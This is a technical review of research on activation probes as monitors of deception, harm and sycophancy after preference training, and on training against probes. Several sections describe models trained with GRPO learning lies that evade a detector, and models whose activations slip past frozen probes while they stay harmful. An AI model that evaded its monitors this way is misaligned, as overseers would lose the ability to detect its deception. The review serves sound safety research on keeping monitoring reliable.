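Retraining the probe recovered much more in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which tested frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 for 1.9% of the probes, while LoRA fine-tuning did so for 43%. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The fine-tuning covered general instructions, safety and privacy, and the paper doesn't describe any of it as preference training, so the figures are only a rough guide to what DPO would do.

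Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for refusal. But the labels for the "refusal" probes recorded whether XSTest classes a prompt as safe or unsafe, not whether the model refused it. These probes could therefore remain accurate even if the model stopped refusing. They would then be good for monitoring harmful requests but poor for monitoring refusals.

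AUROC can also understate a practical loss. Duan's probe for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

Duan found a repair that needs no labels. A developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair. Developers could try it after DPO before paying for new labels.

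### Refusal directions after SFT, reasoning and ORPO

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closer to a controlled comparison of objectives in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They used three methods to train base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: plain SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO.

The two kinds of SFT used matched training data, with 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset called BeaverTails. ORPO needs rejected responses, so it used 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails, apparently without the 16,000 harmless ones. Differences between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data, although the paper describes all the training data as matched.

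| SFT / reasoning SFT / ORPO (%) | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 47.8 / 45.3 / 21.8 | 44.2 / 38.6 / 3.4 | 35.3 / 36.6 / 18.8 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 59.6 / 42.8 / 34.4 | 36.0 / 0.8 / 31.6 | 62.4 / 24.0 / 32.0 |

ORPO gave better results than plain SFT on both measures in all three models. This is surprising if the ORPO training data included no ordinary harmless prompts, though the unsafe rejected responses may have taught the models more precisely what to avoid.

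#### How similar the directions are

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. All three directions also moved away from the base model's. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72.

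They didn't run one model's probe on another, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what such a cosine would cost. Assume that activations vary equally in every direction around the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, and that these averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the cosine between the old probe and the new direction is $c$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{c\,d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

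where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe in exactly the right direction has an AUROC of 0.95, one with a cosine of 0.72 has 0.88 and one with a cosine of 0.1 has 0.57. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Still, a probe can survive a fairly large rotation.

#### Which components matter

To find the components that affect refusal, Nguyen and colleagues ran the model on a harmful prompt and replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt. The components were attention heads and MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every position separately. Components with a positive effect support refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

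| Largest effects | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | Similar across components | MLP in layer 32 (positive) |
| Reasoning SFT | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) |
| ORPO | Spread over several MLPs | Similar across components | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In the paper, an MLP ranks first in Qwen under all three methods, and it stays among the top five components in all 1,000 resamples of the prompts. This contradicts a short online summary of the work, which says at one point that attention heads dominate in Qwen. The ranking is much less certain for Gemma after SFT or ORPO, where many components have similar effects.

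Most probes read the residual stream, a running total to which every head and MLP adds its output. They can pick up a signal from either source, so the split between heads and MLPs matters less for them. A probe attached to a single head is riskier. The Llama head that mattered most after SFT had less than half the effect after ORPO (−0.15).

The choice of layer matters for both kinds. In Llama and Qwen, the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations, peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO. After reasoning SFT it rose gradually with no sharp peak, and in Gemma after ORPO it was largest in the late layers. A developer who changes the objective should therefore retest several layers. A large average difference doesn't guarantee a good probe, because individual prompts may also vary more at that layer. Nguyen and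 colleagues don't report probe accuracy.

Steering along the refusal directions also changed the models' behaviour. In Gemma after ORPO, steering away from refusal cut refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, steering towards refusal lowered attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% in the layers with the largest difference between prompts, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% in the layers where swapping activations had the largest effect. The best layers for reading or steering refusal may therefore come before the layers where the model acts on it.

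Llama was harder to steer. Steering the ORPO-tuned model at half the strength used on Gemma cut its MMLU accuracy from 28.5% to zero. If the model can no longer answer questions, a change in its refusals is weak evidence of what the direction does.

### A sycophantic model after DPO, SimPO and IPO

An independent researcher's blog series on Qwen3 8B tests several objectives against one unwanted behaviour, sycophancy. In the first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the researcher used SFT to make the model agree with users' mistakes and flatter them, then tried to undo this with DPO. Each of the 3,074 preference pairs had an honest response as chosen and a sycophantic one as rejected. Later posts used the same pairs for SimPO and IPO.

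| | Overall sycophancy | Right answers dropped when challenged | Factual accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.256 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Sycophantic model | 0.467 | 60.0% | 48.5% |
| After DPO | 0.268 | 26.4% | 57.7% |
| After SimPO | 0.176 | 10.4% | 55.8% |
| After IPO | 0.281 | 25.7% | 46.6% |

DPO brought the sycophantic model's behaviour almost back to normal. The researcher then fitted probes on the sycophantic model from before DPO to predict, from the end of a prompt, whether the reply would be sycophantic. Applied to the DPO model without retraining, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.677 across all 36 layers. The researcher concludes that DPO hid the sycophancy without removing its internal signature.

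#### How little the gap shows

The same probes had an AUROC of 0.611 on the original model, which never had the sycophancy training, so nearly two thirds of the DPO model's lead over chance was present without that training. The post gives no confidence interval for the 0.066 gap between the two models. The significance test in the next post compares the DPO result with shuffled labels, so it shows that the probe beats chance but doesn't test whether it works better on the DPO model than on the original.

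The probe may also have transferred simply because it detected questions the models couldn't answer. Models probably give in more easily on these questions, and the DPO model still agreed with users' wrong answers fairly often. Because the labels came from each model's own replies, such a probe would predict sycophancy in any version of Qwen, whether or not anything had survived from the training.

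The results for the other objectives changed from post to post. The table shows the AUROC of probes from the sycophantic model.

| Probe tested on | *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* | *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* | *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.611 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| SimPO | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.676 |
| IPO | – | 0.365 | 0.538 |

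The SimPO figure fell by 0.074 between the first two columns, although the researcher describes the protocol as the same. That drop is larger than the gap between DPO and the original model. The figures in the last column are all higher, but it is unclear from the accompanying post whether they are averages over layers, as the earlier figures were. The post also leaves out the original model, so we can't tell how much of DPO's 0.784 is specific to DPO.

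Another test on IPO gave opposite results in two consecutive posts. The researcher removed the main sycophancy direction from the stored activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. In the first post, the new probe did as well as the old one (0.814 and 0.811), which suggested that the signal was spread over many directions. In the second, AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.372, which suggested that it lay in a single direction.

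Only the ranking of the three objectives was consistent. In both posts that include all three, the old probe worked best after DPO, second best after SimPO and worst after IPO.

#### Explaining the differences

After the SimPO result, the researcher suspected that DPO's reference model had preserved the old direction, because that reference was the sycophantic model. But IPO uses the same reference model, and the old probe did even worse on the IPO-trained model, so the researcher dropped the idea. The researcher then hypothesised that DPO's loss lets the model stop changing once it separates the pairs, while IPO's squared loss keeps changing it.

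That explanation is weak too. The post reports that IPO's margin reached 35 when its target was 5. But for another run, at β = 0.5, the post reports a margin of 40 and a loss of 0.06. The target in that run is 1, so the loss means the gain was typically within about 0.25 of the target. The reported margins must be on a different scale, perhaps summed over tokens instead of averaged, so they don't show that IPO overshot. However, there was clear likelihood displacement. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −154 to −256, which may help explain why the IPO model lost so much factual accuracy.

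An AUROC of 0.365 is also weak evidence that the old pattern has gone. Reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.635, so the probe still carries some information. The researcher tested only for values above chance, so couldn't detect this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a below-chance result from a truth probe doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the information.

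The best evidence that DPO left something behind comes from retraining the model rather than from a probe. When the researcher trained the DPO model on sycophantic data again, it became more sycophantic in 5 steps than the original model did in 50. This suggests that DPO had left the weights close to those of the sycophantic model. It doesn't show that the direction found by the probe was responsible, and the post doesn't report a retraining test for SimPO or IPO.

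#### A strong probe on a well-behaved model

*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* describes a later round with a new sycophantic model. This round used a different version of DPO, in which a larger model rewrote the sycophantic replies to produce the chosen responses. The frozen probes had an average AUROC of 0.661 on the original model and 0.701 on the DPO-trained model, again a small gap. The researcher couldn't repeat the first comparison because the original DPO model had been lost.

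At the best layer, newly fitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 on the sycophantic model and 0.877 on this DPO model, even though the DPO model had the lowest sycophancy score in the series (0.166). Such a probe measures how well a model's activations separate its sycophantic replies from its honest ones, not how many sycophantic replies it gives, so a high AUROC doesn't show that training has failed.

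None of the posts tests whether the model uses these directions, as the researcher acknowledges. Removing a direction from stored activations and fitting a new probe shows only whether the information is also present elsewhere, because the model never generates a reply with the direction missing.

The series covers one model family, has one author, and reports results that vary a lot between runs, so it is more useful for learning how to check a probe than for ranking DPO, SimPO and IPO.

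### When a probe reads style instead of deception or harm

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and the wording of a reply is often an easy cue. Suppose a developer fits a harm probe to replies from a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A probe that detected only refusal wording would have an AUROC of 0.90. If DPO then lowered those refusal rates to 60% and 5%, the AUROC would fall to about 0.78. Worse, the probe would miss exactly the 40% of harmful requests that the model complied with. The probe that Goodfire used to trace training data subtracts refusals from harmful replies, so it must contain some of this difference in wording.

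Hedging could confound a deception probe in a similar way. Suppose 80% of the deceptive training examples contain no hedges, compared with 40% of the honest ones. A probe that detected only missing hedges would have an AUROC of 0.70. If preference training then left 90% of both honest and deceptive replies without hedges, the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the false-positive rate would rise from 40% to 90%, even if the model was no more deceptive than before.

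Fine-tuning tends to weaken probes that read the reply more than probes that read only the prompt. In 12 comparisons by Duan, it lowered AUROC by 0.082 for the first kind and 0.030 for the second. Changes in wording are one possible reason, but Duan didn't test for them.

Several studies show that deception probes can respond to features other than deception. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on honest replies that resemble lies on the surface. In these replies, the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, spoke as a medieval peasant, or recited or translated a deceptive line supplied by the user. The probes often had high false-positive rates. Many of the replies contain false statements, so the probes may have detected falsehood rather than intent to deceive.

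*The Truth Was Never Gone* gave models honest or deceptive instructions, then inserted replies that stated nothing true or false about the question. Probes trained to detect deceptive instructions could still tell the two conditions apart. A high AUROC can therefore mean that a probe is detecting the instruction, even when the reply contains no lie.

Better training data can remove some of these cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) trains a probe on short factual statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, where the model is instructed to give a false answer. Answers this short can't vary much in tone.

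There is also evidence that probes can detect more than style. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it always answered the same way. A hint then led the model to give a different answer. That reply counts as deceptive because it contradicts the model's earlier answers, but nothing in its text shows the deception. The paper reports that probes can detect this kind of deception, which a probe for tone alone couldn't do in this test.

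None of these four studies varied hedging or refusal wording while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much either one misleads a probe after preference training. A developer could test this by writing plain and hedged versions of the same honest replies and scoring both with the probe before and after DPO. If the two versions scored differently, the probe would be responding to the hedges. For a harm probe, the equivalent test would compare refusals and safe answers to the same harmless requests, since neither should trigger the probe.

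## Training with a lie detector or a probe in the loop

A developer with a good probe for a property such as deception may want to use it in training as well as for monitoring. The developer can use the probe to help label preference pairs and then train on those labels, or put the probe's score in the loss so that each training step changes the weights to lower the score. With either method, the model could learn to evade the probe without giving up the behaviour. The risk looks greater with the second, because the gradient runs through the probe and gives the change in activations that would lower its score fastest.

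### Labelling pairs with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the use of a lie detector in labelling in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They imagined a company with cheap labellers who believe plausible lies and expensive ones who don't. The lie detector checks every response, and only flagged responses go to an expensive labeller.

The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each contains a system prompt with several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts include a log entry about an app that recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive only if the context directly contradicts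 it.

Cundy and Gleave's detector was a logistic regression on the original model's middle-layer activations at the end of the response. They fitted it to 5% of the examples, which they excluded from the later training. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.993. They could set its detection rate, the share of lies it flagged, by moving the threshold.

They simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The Bradley-Terry model turns these into the probability that the lie becomes the chosen response:

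$$P(\text{undetected lie chosen}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$$

$$P(\text{detected lie chosen}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{1}} = \sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$$

Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but that would require a reward gap of 3, not 2, since $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$. A later study from the same group uses the same rewards and reports 12%.

If the detector catches a share $t$ of the lies, the lie is the chosen response in about $0.73 - 0.61t$ of all pairs. The truth is therefore chosen more often than the lie when the detector catches more than 38% of lies.

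### DPO stayed fairly honest and GRPO often didn't

Cundy and Gleave first used SFT on the chosen responses, and the resulting model seldom lied. They then trained it further with either DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs, or GRPO, which is on-policy. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on the same pairs scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

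The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column follows from the formula above.

| Method | Detection rate | Pairs with the lie chosen | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Across the experiments, DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates, and deception rose smoothly as the detector got worse. With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%. Most of the lies got past the detector used in training.

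Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only through the text it wrote, not through internal changes. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

A strong KL penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the model mostly told undetected lies if the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

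For DPO, β made little difference, and deception stayed below 10% even when β was very low. But the reported test used the 90% detector, and β mattered less for GRPO with that detector too. The test doesn't show that deception would stay low under DPO with a low β and a poor detector.

### Why exploration matters

At a detection rate of 57%, the average reward for a lie is $0.43 \times 2 - 0.57 \times 1 = 0.29$, well below the reward of 1 for the truth. A model that couldn't tell which lies would evade the detector would get more reward by being honest. But a lie that always evades the detector gets a reward of 2. With GRPO, the model writes thousands of its own responses, so it will sometimes produce such a lie by chance, and training then makes similar lies more likely. With DPO, the model trains on one lie per prompt, written by another model, and has to learn from the labels alone why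 labellers chose some lies and rejected others.

DPO's objective doesn't favour honesty more than reinforcement learning's does. For both, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an undetected lie over the truth by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Models trained with DPO stayed honest because training stopped far short of that policy.

Another experiment supports this account. Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a better reward model, trained on the true rewards instead of noisy choices. This provided better information about which lies the detector missed, and made deception more likely. The detector then had to catch about 75% of lies before the model became honest, up from about 60%.

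Exploration may not be the whole explanation, because DPO may also have changed the model less. Nor was this plain DPO. Cundy and Gleave added two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c)$$

The first change is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which treats every label as having a 5% chance of being wrong. It gives the DPO term a finite target, a gain of $\log(0.95/0.05)/\beta$, or about 29 at β = 0.1. The second change is an SFT term on the chosen response, with $\alpha = 0.2$. At a detection rate of 82%, the chosen response is truthful in 77% of pairs, so this term mostly trains the model to imitate truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave didn't report a run without these changes, so a model trained with plain DPO might have lied more.

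### Larger models lie less, but detectors transfer badly

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size up to 8 billion parameters. In June 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation where both work, published a larger study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The study repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. It used on-policy reinforcement learning throughout, so the results don't show how DPO scales. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model would move about the same distance from its reference model.

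At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable at detection rates of 80% and above. Larger models gave slightly better detectors and lied less after SFT, before reinforcement learning began.

Two features of the set-up help explain how the rate could reach 14% with a detector that misses only one lie in a hundred. First, the simulated expert still prefers 12% of detected lies, so the lie is the chosen response in about an eighth of the pairs used for SFT. Second, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected deception with a fixed, very high threshold instead of the training threshold, so some of the 14% could be lies that the training detector would have flagged.

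The main weakness is false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. This table shows the share of honest responses that each detector flagged when it caught 90% of the lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

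The models trained with these detectors were about as honest as before, since the expensive labellers corrected the mistakes, but the scheme lost much of its purpose because the labellers had to review many more honest responses. Suppose a company has 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are lies. With the DolusChat detector for Qwen, the labellers would review 900 lies and about 1,900 honest responses. With a MASK detector that flags 43% of honest responses, they would review about 43,500 responses in all.

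The source of the detector's training text also mattered. When the detector had learned from other models' responses but the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own, the detector flagged more than half of the honest responses at high detection rates. Training the detector on the model's own responses reduced these false positives. This is a reason to train a detector used with DPO on the same kind of responses as the preference pairs, whether on-policy or off-policy.

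A cheaper version of the scheme drops the experts and penalises every flagged response. At high detection rates, it produced about as little undetected deception as the full version. Evidence on how false positives affect it is mixed. Cundy and Gleave saw one model become much more deceptive when the detector flagged many honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no harm at false-positive rates up to about 50%, although their summary for FAR.AI warns that high rates could break the method.

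Both studies are artificial in ways that probably help the detector. Every pair contrasts a truth with a lie, whereas most real pairs would contain two honest responses. The lies also contradict facts in the prompt, so a model could catch them by reading the conversation, without a probe.

### DPO on pairs labelled by a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probe scores to label responses directly, whereas the detector in the DolusChat experiments only determined who labelled a response. They sampled five replies from Gemma 3 1B to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the chosen response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. They then trained on these pairs with standard DPO at β = 0.1. For comparison, they labelled pairs with a separate classifier that read only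 the text.

After training, they measured whether probes could still separate toxic replies from the rest. They had not used the held-out probes in the table for labelling.

| Source of labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, labelling probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

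The untrained model gave toxic replies to 23% of the test comments, so all three runs reduced toxicity. Toxicity remained easier to detect after training on probe labels than on the classifier's labels, the opposite of what a critic of this approach would expect.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO has to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, which encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. They add that the classifier provides no such incentive because the model has no access to the representations behind the classifier's judgements. But the model has no access to the probe's representations either, since it receives only pairs of texts in both runs.

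The gap might instead come from how the probes were scored. The text classifier also supplied the labels for the AUROC test, and training against it may have left mainly borderline toxic replies, which are harder for any probe to separate from non-toxic ones. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since each method had one run and the toxicity rates come from just 100 comments. The experiment shows that labelling pairs with a probe needn't ruin the probe, but it's too small to show that this makes monitoring easier.

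### Putting a frozen probe in the loss

Wehner and Fritz also tried the second use. They fine-tuned the same model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\, p_{\mathrm{probe}}(h)$$

The probe stayed fixed while the gradient passed through it to the model's weights. Ordinary SFT raised toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and with the penalty they still rose to 35%. The penalty slightly lowered the training probe's AUROC, to 0.942 from 0.974 after ordinary SFT, but a refitted probe reached 0.973.

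*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used probes as the only signal for what to change and found a much larger difference between methods. Both models in the study complied with most harmful requests. The researchers had removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals, while Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had never had a mechanism for refusing.

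At each step, the model replied to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. A probe scored every token of the replies, with a positive score $z$ for harmful, and the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens. A token with a score of 1 contributes 2 to the first term, and a token with a score of −1 or lower contributes nothing. The training therefore pushes activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary and then leaves them alone.

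The second term, the KL anchor, keeps the model's general abilities. The KL penalty in RLHF compares the trained model with the original on the responses being trained, but the anchor compares them only on a fixed pool of 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers, so it doesn't hold the model to its old replies to harmful requests. The coefficient was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. These values aren't comparable with a β of 0.1 in DPO because they weight a different quantity.

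### Frozen probes failed and updated probes worked

When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their activations had moved out of the region the probe flagged, while harmful and benign text remained as easy to separate as before.

The researchers then refitted the probe after every training step, starting from its previous weights and using the same labelled examples. This kept the probe up to date as the activations changed, and the behaviour changed too. They also tried a set of 16 non-linear probes, all of which had to classify a token as safe.

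The table shows average harm scores from 0 to 1 on 40 harmful requests, asked plainly and with the start of a compliant answer already written (prefilling).

| Harm score | Mistral, plain | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, plain | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
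| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For comparison, the original Llama, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on plain requests and 0.59 with prefilling.

Updating the probes also improved honesty in Qwen3 14B. On 100 prompts that pressed the model to contradict its beliefs, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer and to 75% with the best set of probes. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one insisted that the animal was real. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts, so the two higher figures are probably a little inflated.

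#### Was the comparison with DPO fair?

The study also compared the methods on Mistral with identical sets of 500 to 5,000 paired examples. Probe training gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and general ability at the smaller sizes, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs.

The probe method and DPO used the same labelled data, but the probe method also generated about 800 replies of its own and used the anchor's 1,000 ordinary examples. DPO at β = 0.1 learned only from the fixed pairs and its built-in reference model. Running DPO on the model's own replies, or with ordinary instructions mixed in, would show how much of the advantage comes from the probe.

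The study also tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for a suffix that makes a model comply. On Llama, DPO with 750 pairs had the best score, at 0.03. But the same model scored 0.52 on plain requests, and both starting models scored lower under attack than without it. An attack that makes models less harmful is a poor test of their defences, so these results give little support to either side.

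### A recipe instead of a refusal

At the selected checkpoints, the models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many broke down into repetition or nonsense.

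This happens because the loss penalises activations that look harmful but includes no example of a refusal and no description of a good reply. A recipe or broken text avoids the penalty as well as "I can't help with that" does. This also affects the comparison with DPO, because nonsense replies get low harm scores and broken text was especially common on Mistral.

A closely related conference paper, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same behaviour in the same kinds of models and calls the harmless reinterpretations soft refusals. Soft refusals are in one respect worse for users than ordinary refusals, because they don't make clear that the model has declined.

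The models trained with updated probes also make over-refusal harder to measure. They refused at most 6% of XSTest's safe prompts, close to the starting models' 1% to 2%. But they don't openly refuse harmful requests either, so a count of refusals would be low whatever they had learned. A test for this method should check whether the model answered the harmless question the user asked.

In the honesty experiment, the replies stayed coherent and on topic. The probe's benign examples were honest answers to the same kind of prompt, which may have given the model a clearer alternative to the unwanted behaviour during training.

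### Ordinary fine-tuning removed the gains

The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, for only 75 steps. The harm score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. (A newer judge model scored this test, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above.)

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small update on top of a model built to comply, and that further training overrode it. The original model learned to refuse during much longer post-training. They didn't run the same test on their DPO models. Guan and colleagues' DPO models also lost their protection against a role-play jailbreak after ordinary fine-tuning, so the weakness may not be specific to probes.

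Once 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model became harmful. The original Llama scored 0.86, and the model trained with 16 probes did somewhat better at 0.66. The result with harmless data matters more to a developer, though, because customers often fine-tune models on ordinary data without meaning to make them unsafe.

### Should anyone train on a monitoring signal?

The usual objection to this kind of training predates these experiments, and Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden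 technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and keep their tools for reading its internals as an independent check on whether the training worked.

Byrnes agrees with both about straightforward training of language models, unless the tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. The title defends a different, brain-like design, in which the reward depends on what the system believes but can't directly rewrite those beliefs. Even there, Byrnes notes, a system that happens to deceive without being detected will be rewarded for it and do it more often. Cundy and Gleave's results with GRPO look like a case of this, although their detector only influenced the labels.

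*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents evidence that probing can remain a useful check after this kind of training. The researchers accept that the objection applies to their frozen probes. But when they fitted new linear probes to the models trained with probes that were updated during training, the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. They conclude that training on internals needn't undermine later audits, but leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

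This counters the claim that such training must destroy the signal, but it's less reassuring about monitoring in use. The main readability test used texts from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text that someone else wrote. A monitor has to catch the trained model's own remaining bad replies, which may differ from those texts. On the honesty benchmark, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after.

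The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Refitting the probe blocks the easiest way to evade it, but training then keeps pushing against whatever a linear probe can find. With enough steps, this could favour representations that no linear probe can read, and the study is too short to rule that out.

Knowing whether the training has worked is harder. Frozen and updated probes could both reach a low loss, and the researchers could tell them apart because another model read the replies and scored the harm. A probe would be most valuable for deception that nobody can spot in the text, where no such score would be available. A developer would then need another check that had played no part in training, the kind that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz want to protect.

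There is therefore a stronger case for using a detector to label preference data than for including it in the loss. Cundy and Gleave recommend labelling this way only with a detector that catches over 90% of lies, an off-policy method such as DPO, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, and separate monitors that are not used in training. These conditions also limit the method's benefits, because off-policy training with little exploration is less able to find better behaviour, as well as less able to find lies that evade the detector.
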